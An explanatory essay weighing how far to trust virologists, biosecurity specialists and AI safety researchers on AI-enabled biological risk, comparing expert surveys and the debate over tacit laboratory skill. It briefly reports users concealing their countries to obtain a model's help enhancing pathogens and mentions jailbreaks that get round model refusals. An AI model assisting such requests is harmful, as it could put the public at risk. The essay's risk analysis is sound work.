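# Deferring to virologists and biosecurity specialists on AI-related biological risk

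## Who is disagreeing, and about what

AI models can now answer detailed questions about laboratory biology, and many people who work on AI safety expect them to make it easier for someone to start a deadly epidemic. Many virologists and other biologists think the danger is smaller, or of a different kind. An outsider cannot check most of what either side says and has to decide whom to believe. Philosophers use the word "deference" for adopting another person's judgement, wholly or in part, because of who that person is and not because one has checked the reasons. A patient who takes the dose a pharmacist recommends is deferring, and that case is easy because everyone agrees who the expert is. AI and epidemics are a harder case because the relevant knowledge is spread across several professions, and few people belong to more than one.

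*We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion board for people who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good), argues that virology takes years to learn, so outsiders cannot settle by argument alone how dangerous an engineered pandemic is and should rely on experts. But the author found only three surveys of expert concern, thought two of them biased and the third very small, and concluded that nobody knows what the experts think. The post calls for a large survey of virologists and biosecurity specialists, chosen regardless of how worried they already are.

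A commenter agreed with polling virologists, but doubted that they could judge well how much AI adds to the danger: "AI people are better calibrated on virology than virology people are on AI." If this asymmetry claim is right, it changes whom an outsider should listen to. The same commenter also made two points in virologists' favor. The first was that so few people know both fields that podcasts tend to invite an AI person who has read a little virology, which introduces errors that a poll of virologists could correct. The second was that people learn a humility from laboratory work that they don't learn from computers and theory. Another commenter wanted a policy analyst to write out the possible scenarios and virologists to judge only the separate steps, on the grounds that specialists are "usually quite myopic". Neither commenter gave evidence.

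The author's own replies show how hard it is to defer consistently to experts. The author puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology at about one in ten million, partly on the grounds that very few experts worry about engineered pandemics, though the post says nobody has measured how many do. The author also admits to not having looked into mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with mirror-image molecules, which another commenter then offers as a counterexample. Without a poll of experts, the author relied on the kind of argument that the post tells outsiders to distrust.

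### What each group knows at first hand

AI researchers in general design, train and test models. They know how quickly models have improved and where they still fail, but most do not work on catastrophic harm. The "AI people" in the comment are presumably the AI safety community, a much smaller group of researchers, funders and writers who work on reducing severe harm from AI. Some of them test models for dangerous abilities and see what a model will do with its safeguards off, which few virologists have seen.

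Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott present the AI safety researchers' case in *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that few people have expertise in virology because it takes several degrees to acquire and outsiders can hardly read the published literature, and that a model that can troubleshoot laboratory work for anyone who asks lowers that barrier. The worry has spread well beyond safety researchers. The broadcaster Alsumaria reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who signed a 2026 open letter warning of AI-derived biological weapons. They are credible on what models can do, but they are not virologists.

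Virologists usually have laboratory training, and they know how experiments go wrong and what to do about it. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentorship and find hard to write down. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives tacit knowledge as a reason why a model's general usefulness might not carry over into science. SecureBio helped make the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, to compare models with virologists.

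Many virologists use AI as a research tool. The American Society for Virology's *Artificial Intelligence and Virology* advises caution about claims that AI can predict outbreaks until better field diagnostics and data exist, and recommends building skills in handling and validating data. This advice reflects sound knowledge of what AI can do in one job, which is different from knowing how capable general-purpose models will be in two years.

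Biosecurity specialists work to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms. Some trained in laboratories, while others came from security studies, law or public health. They have first-hand knowledge of weapons programmes, accidents, treaties and the people who have tried to do harm. A virologist may be able to say whether an experiment would work, but usually has no special way of knowing whether the person who ran it was working for an army.

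Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They do not need first-hand knowledge of viruses or AI. They are skilled at starting from how often similar things have happened and then adjusting their estimates by the right amount. In the tournament that *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers, they generally gave lower estimates of biological risks than biorisk experts did.

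People often group virologists and biosecurity specialists together as "the experts", and the Forum post partly does this by proposing one survey for both. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a more careful design, with separate samples of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. All three groups forecast the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, which tested how access to language models affected novices' ability to do molecular biology in a laboratory.

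Such a trial measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Excellent advice gives no uplift to someone who would have found it in a textbook, and little to someone who lacks the manual skill to carry it out.

### Three questions that people run together

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, writes that the disclosure intensified the debate over whether to slow AI down. He looks for a position between "doomers" and the biologists who dismiss them, and he names people who know both AI and virus design and are sceptical of the alarm.

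According to Wain-Hobson's summary of the press reaction in *Anthropic Park 2*, people with security and public-health backgrounds tended to see danger, academics tended to play it down, and very few virologists spoke at all. He writes weekly essays on risky virology research and is scathing about his colleagues, so his tally is not neutral. The individual remarks he quotes are more useful than the tally because the speakers are answering different questions, and the following three could all be right. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist, had seen nothing in the cases that people could not have achieved without AI, but thought that AI put such work within reach of more people and so raised the risk of misuse. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said one could not tell whether the research had any link to a state weapons programme without knowing the researcher's publications, institution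 and funding. Kevin Esvelt, an evolutionary biologist at MIT, saw no evidence of an imminent attack but was very worried about AI speeding up advanced biology at a time when drug supply chains are fragile and trust in health agencies is falling.

**How likely is a human-caused epidemic?** Biological risk here means the chance of large-scale harm from a disease outbreak, mainly one that people cause by accident or on purpose. That chance depends on how often laboratories have accidents, which states keep weapons programmes, and how many people both want to cause mass death and are able to. Virology covers only part of this. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Evidently most people with the training have no wish to attack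 anyone. Biosecurity specialists study motives and past programmes, so they are best placed to answer this question, and superforecasters are a useful check on them.

The answer also depends on how severe an epidemic is meant. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk by 2100 of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers, at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. *Exaggerating the risks* argues that Ord gives too little support for either number. A virologist who finds 1 in 30 absurd may still think an epidemic that kills millions quite likely, and the two views are easy to confuse in a short interview.

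**How much does AI change that likelihood?** Answering this question about uplift requires knowing what models can do now and will soon do, and which obstacles currently stop people. The people who test models on biological tasks are best placed to answer it, and many of them belong to the AI safety community, but they depend on virologists to tell them which obstacles are real. The question also covers several different cases. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," as the researcher David Manheim told Transformer. One case is a chatbot that coaches a beginner. Another came up in Robert Wiblin's March 2026 interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange for the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Scientists had used an AI model to design genomes for entirely new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and many of them were viable when built. That result is evidence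 of what trained scientists can do with AI, but it doesn't show what a beginner could do.

The rarity of attacks supports arguments on both sides. If attacks are rare because few people have the motive, then giving more people the skill changes little. But the few who do have the motive mostly lack a doctorate, and a good enough model would help them most. How much risk AI adds therefore depends on how many of the people with the motive already have the skill.

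A single risk estimate hides these differences. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1 in 200 without AI and thinks AI doubles it, while another puts it at 1 in 100 and thinks AI adds nothing. Both would put today's risk at 1 in 100, but only the first has any reason to restrict AI models. The commenter who made the asymmetry claim saw this problem and wanted to ask virologists about specific items, such as screening gene-synthesis orders or whether a first-timer could carry out key techniques.

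**What should anyone do about it?** People can agree on this even if they disagree about both likelihoods. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* quotes the biologist Claus Wilke, who regards talk of AI superviruses as fear-mongering. Wilke lists surveillance, vaccination, research into faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air among the things that protect people from deadly viruses, whatever their origin. The people he criticises would support much of this list. The posts collected under EA Forum's *Global catastrophic biological risk* include several on ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light and early detection of new pathogens.

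Peeter Laas, who has a doctorate in gene technology and served for 13 years on a European country's bioadvisory board, calls spending on obscure pandemic and bioweapon threats wasteful. He cites the $40–50 billion that he says the United States has spent since 2001 on anthrax research, for a disease with a few thousand cases a year worldwide. His complaint is mainly about value for money, and it could be correct even if the risk were high.

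Public-health officials and policymakers are best placed to answer this third question because they know what measures cost and how well they work, but they have no special expertise on its ethical part. Surveying virologists won't settle that part either. One commenter on the Forum post argued that the future is so large that the work is worth doing whether the chance of a pandemic is 0.1% or 10%. The post's author replied that nobody knows enough about the far future to count it that way.

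### The asymmetry claim in two halves

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about 10 of them should occur. If 25 occur, the probabilities were too low, and if only 2 occur, they were too high. A single forecast shows almost nothing about calibration. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge, since a person who always quotes the long-run average may be well calibrated without ever identifying which years are riskier.

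Calibration is also different from humility. Someone who modestly answers "50%" to everything is badly calibrated if only 5% of the events occur. Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) credits leading bioscientists with being aware of how little they know, much as the commenter did. But it contrasts them with "accelerationists", who want to build AI faster, not with people who worry about AI.

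Taken literally, the asymmetry claim is about scored forecasts and has two parts that can be tested separately. The commenter may, however, have meant only "better informed".

- **AI people's accuracy on biology.** Ask members of the AI safety community to forecast biological results, such as how novices will perform in a laboratory trial, and score them against virologists on the same questions.
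- **Biologists' accuracy on AI.** Ask virologists and biosecurity specialists when a model will reach a given score on a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, and score them against AI researchers on the same questions.

Each group's predictions outside its field need to be compared with those of specialists in that field, because the two subjects may not be equally hard to predict. If virologists misjudge the date of an AI milestone by four years and AI researchers misjudge it by three, the virologists' error is only one year larger. The asymmetry claim holds if AI researchers trail virologists on biology by less than virologists trail AI researchers on AI. Even then, they could be worse than virologists at virology, so it would not follow that anyone should prefer AI researchers' views on the subject.

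The question people care about most, whether there will be a human-caused epidemic, is nearly useless for testing which experts forecast better. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1 in 200 a year and another at 1 in 50. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 95% on the first estimate and 82% on the second, so that outcome would do little to show which expert was right. Useful scoring has to use questions that resolve sooner, such as the results of laboratory trials and the dates on which models pass particular tests.

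## What surveys of each group show

Respondents in the two largest surveys of AI researchers said what worries them about AI, while those in the main surveys of biologists and biosecurity specialists estimated how likely an epidemic is. The results also depend on who replied, and in most of these surveys only a small share of the people invited did.

### AI researchers, with and without a list

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They emailed about 18,500 working addresses and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. They kept the invitation vague about the subject so that it would not attract mainly people with strong opinions, and they offered a $50 reward. The answers date from October 2023, although the journal version came out in 2025.

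A subset of 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. One scenario was AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, with engineered viruses as the example, and 73% thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

The 73% figure is easy to overinterpret. "Powerful tools" covers much more than viruses, so a respondent thinking of malware could have given the same answer. Grace and colleagues also point out that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably answer "extreme", so the 73% is compatible with almost any view of the probability. Respondents could also rate as many scenarios highly as they liked, and every scenario on the list got one of the two top ratings from more than 30% of them.

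In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of recent AI papers, without offering payment (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 responses were usable. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and the team sorted the 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, while existential risk was at 3.4%.

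Several topics appear in both surveys, though the categories do not match exactly.

| Topic | Deserves substantial or extreme concern, from a list (Grace and colleagues) | Named as the one top worry, in own words (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation of opinion | 79% | 1.9% |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools / malicious use of any kind | 73% | 10.6% |
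| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |

The question format accounts for most of the drop in AI researchers' reported concern about false information between 2023 and 2024 (first row), and presumably for most of the drop for weapons too. O'Donovan and colleagues also showed their respondents a list of possible harms taken from a survey of the British public, and cybercrime ranked among the top three. When the same researchers answered in their own words, only 1.2% mentioned security risks and 0.9% fraud, although the malicious use category probably included some answers about crime.

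O'Donovan and colleagues call their 3% figure a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks. It shows that extinction is rarely an AI researcher's main worry, but people can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. The figure has little to do with epidemics, because the team's sample answer for the category is about rogue AI taking over. The team had no category for biology, though it kept categories as small as 0.1%. Either very few researchers thought of biological weapons unprompted, or the coders filed their answers under malicious use.

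The London team also criticises Grace and colleagues for asking researchers to predict the future as if they had privileged access to it, and notes that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. The criticism applies mainly to the forecasting questions, where the survey's own results support it. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the same chance of fully automating every occupation at 2116, although the two outcomes are nearly the same.

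Both teams sampled AI researchers in general. Their results indicate that a large majority of AI researchers agree that AI-assisted weapons are a serious concern when someone suggests it, but few raise the subject themselves. Neither result gives a probability or describes the AI safety community.

### A panel of AI-risk specialists

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a panel closer to that community, with 272 members from 37 countries. Members needed either two years in a relevant job, for instance at an AI lab, safety organisation or think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. According to the study's public page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, but also risk managers from banks and other large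 companies.

The researchers, mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel completed three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. For the category "weapons and cyberattacks", they assigned an average of 21.0% to catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%), assuming that governments and companies take no new measures specific to AI. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the average fell to 12%.

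The category is very wide, covering malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The definition of catastrophe is also wide. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something intangible, such as privacy or democratic norms. Panel members gave all 24 risks in the study at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with the pragmatic measures in place. One of the 24 is exposure to toxic content such as hate speech. It is hard to see how that could kill a million people in five years, so the panel must often have had other kinds of harm in mind. Some members may also have been reluctant to give any outcome a probability near zero.

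Recruitment probably raised the numbers further. The team could trace 826 invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. Most of the others presumably came through a public form for volunteers or through professional networks. Members rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry more than other experts, and that people may worry most about their own specialty. They describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

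The team also had every member of the panel, all AI-risk specialists, choose three top concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, more than twice the 12.5% that random choice would have given each risk. Still, nearly three quarters of the panel left the whole category out of their top three.

### Biologists and biosecurity specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert surveys, did the largest study on the biology side. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%.

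According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 46 experts included faculty from top molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering-biology consortium, think-tank researchers, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about a quarter in biosecurity alone, and about a sixth in laboratory biology alone. Most had a doctorate. The group was well qualified but was not a sample of virologists.

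The researchers then asked for forecasts conditional on each of thirteen capabilities that AI models might have by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5%, five times the baseline. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. One would expect the opposite order, since practical success by beginners is much closer to an actual attack than a good score on written questions. With 46 respondents, the difference may well be noise, but it suggests that the exact size of these increases is unreliable.

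The experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. The researchers asked them to suppose that AI companies keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and that the law requires synthetic DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Under these assumptions, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which undoes about nine tenths of the increase. Superforecasters gave similar estimates of how much AI would raise the risk, and they also expected safeguards to lower it substantially.

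Most participants expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected AI to match the top virology team after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team when the institute and SecureBio tested it in April 2025, within months of the survey. A second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

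It is therefore unclear which number now represents the experts' opinion. Taken at face value, the condition holds and the answer is 1.5%. But someone who thinks an event is five years away may answer a conditional question about it by imagining a world in which AI has surprised everyone in many other ways too. Forecasters in a later Forecasting Research Institute survey were also less impressed by AI's abilities. Asked about the Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory, they thought a fivefold uplift in a future trial would be accompanied by only a doubling of the risk. Most slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028 after seeing the Active Site results.

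The study's main weakness is non-response. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that the institute invited about 1,500 experts, of whom the 46 participants were 3%, and warned them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People who will spend that much time on a question are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 150 of the 1,500 were seriously worried about AI and epidemics, and 14 of them took part, along with 32 of the other 1,350. Worried people would then make up 10% of those invited and 30% of the sample. No one knows whether this happened. If there was a bias of this kind, the true median among biologists would be below 0.3%. The long questionnaire also had a benefit, since the people who finished it had thought about their answers.

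### The tournament's fourteen "biorisk experts"

The same institute ran an earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom the organisers classed as biorisk experts. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, eight of the 14 were graduate students. The rest were mostly policy researchers, with two medical doctors and one professor. Six worked on health security and one on synthetic biology, and the listed specialties do not include virology. Only seven completed the final survey, which provided the figures for the two most severe outcomes.

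The Forum post about expert concern describes the group as 12 graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and wrongly gives 0.8% as their final estimate for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100. The institute reports 0.8% as the superforecasters' median and 3% as the biorisk experts' median.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters (median) | Biorisk experts (median) |
|---|---|---|
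| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

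Biorisk experts and superforecasters disagree most about how far an engineered epidemic could go. Their estimates of the chance that one kills over 1% of humanity differ by a factor of less than three, but their estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred. Dividing one median by another is only roughly informative, but the biorisk experts' figures imply that about one in three of the epidemics that kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with about one in eighty for the superforecasters.

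The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces their medians for earlier dates, including an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people (about 80 million) by 2050. Yet their median forecast for the number of biological attacks causing more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by anyone else. Accidental releases of engineered viruses are unlikely to explain the difference, because the experts expected only 0.5 laboratory escapes killing even 1,000 people by 2050, and few such escapes would go on to kill 80 million. The institute suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the experts had another route in mind, such as a release by an AI.

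The tournament's organisers advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and approached groups that work on existential risk, so they expect that their biorisk experts were more worried than attendees of an ordinary health-security conference would be. The 2025 study supports this. The tournament's experts gave a 1.22% chance by 2030, or about 0.18% a year, that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of people. The experts in 2025 gave 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The tournament's death threshold was about 800 times higher, but the annual probability was only about 40% lower. Even so, every group in the tournament, including the specialists in existential risk, thought biology was less likely than either AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe.

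### Two small studies

Sabra and colleagues (2026) had a much better response rate in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*. Thirteen of the 25 experienced biosecurity experts they invited took part, and seven of the 13 considered themselves highly knowledgeable about synthetic biological weapons. The experts ranked hypothetical threats by how much each concerned them. Naturally occurring pathogens tended to rank first, followed by the accidental release of a natural pathogen and then its deliberate release.

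This ranking counts against the idea that biosecurity specialists see engineered pandemics as the main danger. They may still think the danger is serious, since a ranking contains no probabilities and the second item on a list may worry them nearly as much as the first. The panel was also very small, with 13 members, and experts can differ widely. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, a small group of experts rated the risk of misuse from four research projects on a five-point scale, and their ratings for two of the projects spanned four of the five points. With that much spread, replacing a few members of a panel of 13 could change its ranking.

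None of these surveys sampled virologists specifically. The closest source is *Virologist Opinions*, a set of interviews about AI and research that others could misuse. The virologists were cautiously optimistic about AI in the life sciences and expected the tools to improve, though several described AI giving them wrong or incomplete answers. They doubted that AI could help anyone design a worse pathogen, arguing that nature is better at this than people are and that scientists cannot routinely do it themselves. They also had trouble seeing why someone who wanted to cause harm would use AI, since they thought biology already offers deadly options and is too unpredictable to make a good weapon. The interviews give the reasons for these opinions but can't show how common they are.

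### Why 21% against 0.3% is not the gap

The AI panel's 21% covers five years and the biology experts' 0.3% covers one, so comparing them requires converting them to the same period. If the event has a constant yearly chance p, the chance of five years without it is (1 − p)⁵. For the AI panel that is 0.79, whose fifth root is about 0.954, so p is about 4.6% a year. For the biology experts, 0.997⁵ is about 0.985, so 0.3% a year is about 1.5% over five years. On either timescale the AI panel's estimate is roughly 15 times as large.

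The AI panel and the biology experts could give these numbers even if they agreed completely about biology. For example, a member of the AI panel might give an 18% chance over five years to cyberattacks that cause more than $100 billion in damage, 2% to a catastrophe from autonomous weapons, and 1.5% to an AI-assisted epidemic. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 21%, which matches the panel's average. This person's figure for an epidemic is the same as the median biology expert's.

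The two groups rated events that only partly overlap. The AI panel rated harm from the use of AI as a weapon, most of which does not involve disease. The biology experts rated epidemics with a human cause, which on an ordinary reading include laboratory accidents and attacks in which AI played no role. The damage the AI panel rated may also add up from many incidents over five years, while the biology experts' question requires a single large epidemic. Saeri and colleagues originally set their financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

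The AI panel's catastrophe requires ten times as many deaths as the biologists' epidemic if only deaths are counted, which should make it less likely. But financial losses or damage to democracy can also qualify, so the panel's threshold may be easier to meet in that respect, with no deaths required. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe meant 800 million deaths and estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

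Part of the gap may also come from the choice of average, since the 21% is a mean and the 0.3% is a median. A few very high answers can make the mean several times larger than the median. When Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 AI researchers for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent, the mean answer was 16.2%, about three times the median of 5%.

Different assumptions about AI also affect the comparison. The AI panel answered in late 2025, after models had matched the top virology team, and assumed no new safeguards. The biology experts answered before that result, and most thought it was years off. Using their estimate of the risk if models reached that level, 1.5% a year, reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates from 15 to 3. None of these adjustments shows that the groups agree. An AI safety researcher may well think an epidemic is ten times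 as likely as a virologist does, but the surveys cannot confirm it.

### What a fair comparison would ask

A fair survey would put identical questions to each group in the same month, because models change quickly. Three questions would do most of the work:

- What is the chance that a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people by the end of 2030?
- What would that chance be if nobody had access to AI models better than those of 2022?
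- How does the total divide between accidents, state programmes, and individuals or small groups?

AI safety researchers and virologists disagree about AI if they differ only on the first question, and about biology, laboratories and human motives if they differ on the second. Repeating the first question with a threshold of 80 million deaths would show whether they disagree about how often such epidemics start or about how bad they get. The tournament's two groups were furthest apart on how bad they get.

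Everyone surveyed would need the same short briefing on what current models can do, so that ignorance of recent test results is not mistaken for a judgement about risk. They would also need the same examples of rare events and their odds. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked, and were much lower when they first saw the odds of some unlikely events.

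The researchers could recruit virologists much as Grace and colleagues recruited AI researchers, by collecting authors' names from virology journals instead of AI conferences, inviting a random selection, keeping the invitation vague and paying for replies. An earlier survey of life scientists about biosecurity education had a response rate of 15.7%, almost the same as Grace and colleagues got. At that rate, about 2,000 invitations would bring in 300 virologists, enough to estimate a percentage to within about six points, ignoring any bias in who replies. Biosecurity specialists and AI safety researchers would each need a separate sample, drawn from staff and author lists rather than from volunteers. The questionnaire would have to take minutes rather than hours, so people would answer less carefully. The researchers could measure that effect by paying a random subset to spend a day on the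 same questions.

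## Whether hands-on laboratory skill still limits the danger

The survey answers reflect a factual dispute about what keeps people from making biological weapons today. If the main obstacle is information, AI is removing it, because a model can explain almost anything in the published literature. If the obstacle is laboratory skill, access to materials, or a shortage of people who want to start an epidemic, better explanations make much less difference. Many people with laboratory careers think skill, materials and motive are the main limits, while many people in AI safety think AI is now supplying the skill.

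### Why practitioners think information is not the obstacle

Abi Olvera, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for a series of three essays in 2026. The first, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, begins with attackers' motives. Viruses make poor weapons because nobody can time or aim them, and an attacker who vaccinated his own side first would give the plan away. For almost any practical aim, a bomb, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes those easier too. This argument is convincing for armies and groups with political goals, but less so for someone who wants as many deaths as possible and doesn't care whose, since such a person might see uncontrollable spread as an advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, worries that if enough people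 like that have an easy way to kill millions, one will eventually use it.

In the second essay, *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera points out that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but beginners lack the tacit knowledge to carry them out. A written protocol may tell them to handle a sample gently, but only practice teaches how gently, and a beginner who ruins the sample often can't tell why. Her main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a staff of doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a rooftop and harmed no one. Several separate things had gone wrong, and nobody in the group had the experience to notice.

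Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the scholarly case for this in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers state programmes as well as Aum. She argues that the crucial knowledge was held by teams rather than recorded in documents, which made it hard to pass on, and that secrecy and poor management made this worse. Critics of "de-skilling", the idea that technology is making skilled hands unnecessary, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that AI's instructions can contain serious errors that a beginner won't recognise, and that even with perfect instructions, the beginner would still have to learn the skills and adapt to local conditions.

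The historical record is too thin to settle the matter. Olvera counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else has held people back. The anthrax letters were probably sent by a senior researcher in the American biodefence programme, who already had the necessary skill. This suggests that skill matters and that spreading it would be dangerous.

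In the last essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that AI helps with research and planning. But an attacker has to complete many steps in a row, most of them physical, and the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. With seven steps and a 50% chance at each, the attacker succeeds about 0.8% of the time (0.5⁷). Making one step certain only raises this to 1.6%.

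Small improvements at each step also multiply, though. If AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 71%, the whole chain would work 9% of the time, more than eleven times as often. The calculation also allows only one attempt per step. With three attempts at each, the chance of getting through all seven is 39%, even without AI. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether an attacker can notice a failure and try again. Olvera's strongest material explains why this is hard. Biological samples spoil, faults often come to light several steps late, and someone working in secret can't call a repair technician or ask a colleague.

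### How much skill an attacker would need

A reader who had worked with DNA called the second essay "a slight exaggeration" in a reply. The reader wrote that ordinary hand-eye coordination is enough for the vast majority of solutions, and that first-year chemistry students learn to spot the measurement errors that Olvera says take long experience to recognize. The reader thought Aum had been freakishly incompetent and that other groups might not be. For instance, the followers of the guru Rajneesh who used salmonella to influence a local election in the United States in 1984 were more methodical. The reader did not expect biological weapons to become a huge problem very soon, but thought that tacit knowledge was too easy an explanation.

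In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), SecureBio scientists with about sixty years of laboratory experience between them, make a similar argument. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for both easy and hard laboratory skills, which makes the easy ones seem harder than they are. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol reliably or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to different conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

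Jia and colleagues disagree with Olvera less than their title suggests. Both accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs it. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, while Olvera's interviewees describe undocumented problems at nearly every stage. Outsiders can't check either claim, because the evidence would consist of details that responsible people don't publish.

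In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their main cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemical syntheses needed for a bomb. The case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn more than experts expect, but small errors may matter more in biology than in chemistry. Olvera argues that a trace of contamination in a chemical usually stays a trace, whereas a single stray bacterium can multiply and take over a culture within hours.

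### What a written test can show about practical skill

If beginners can't notice and fix failures, the Virology Capabilities Test is aimed at the right skill. Each of its 322 questions lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. SecureBio gave about three dozen virologists questions from their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and any resource allowed except AI models and colleagues. SecureBio and its partners reported in April 2025 that the virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

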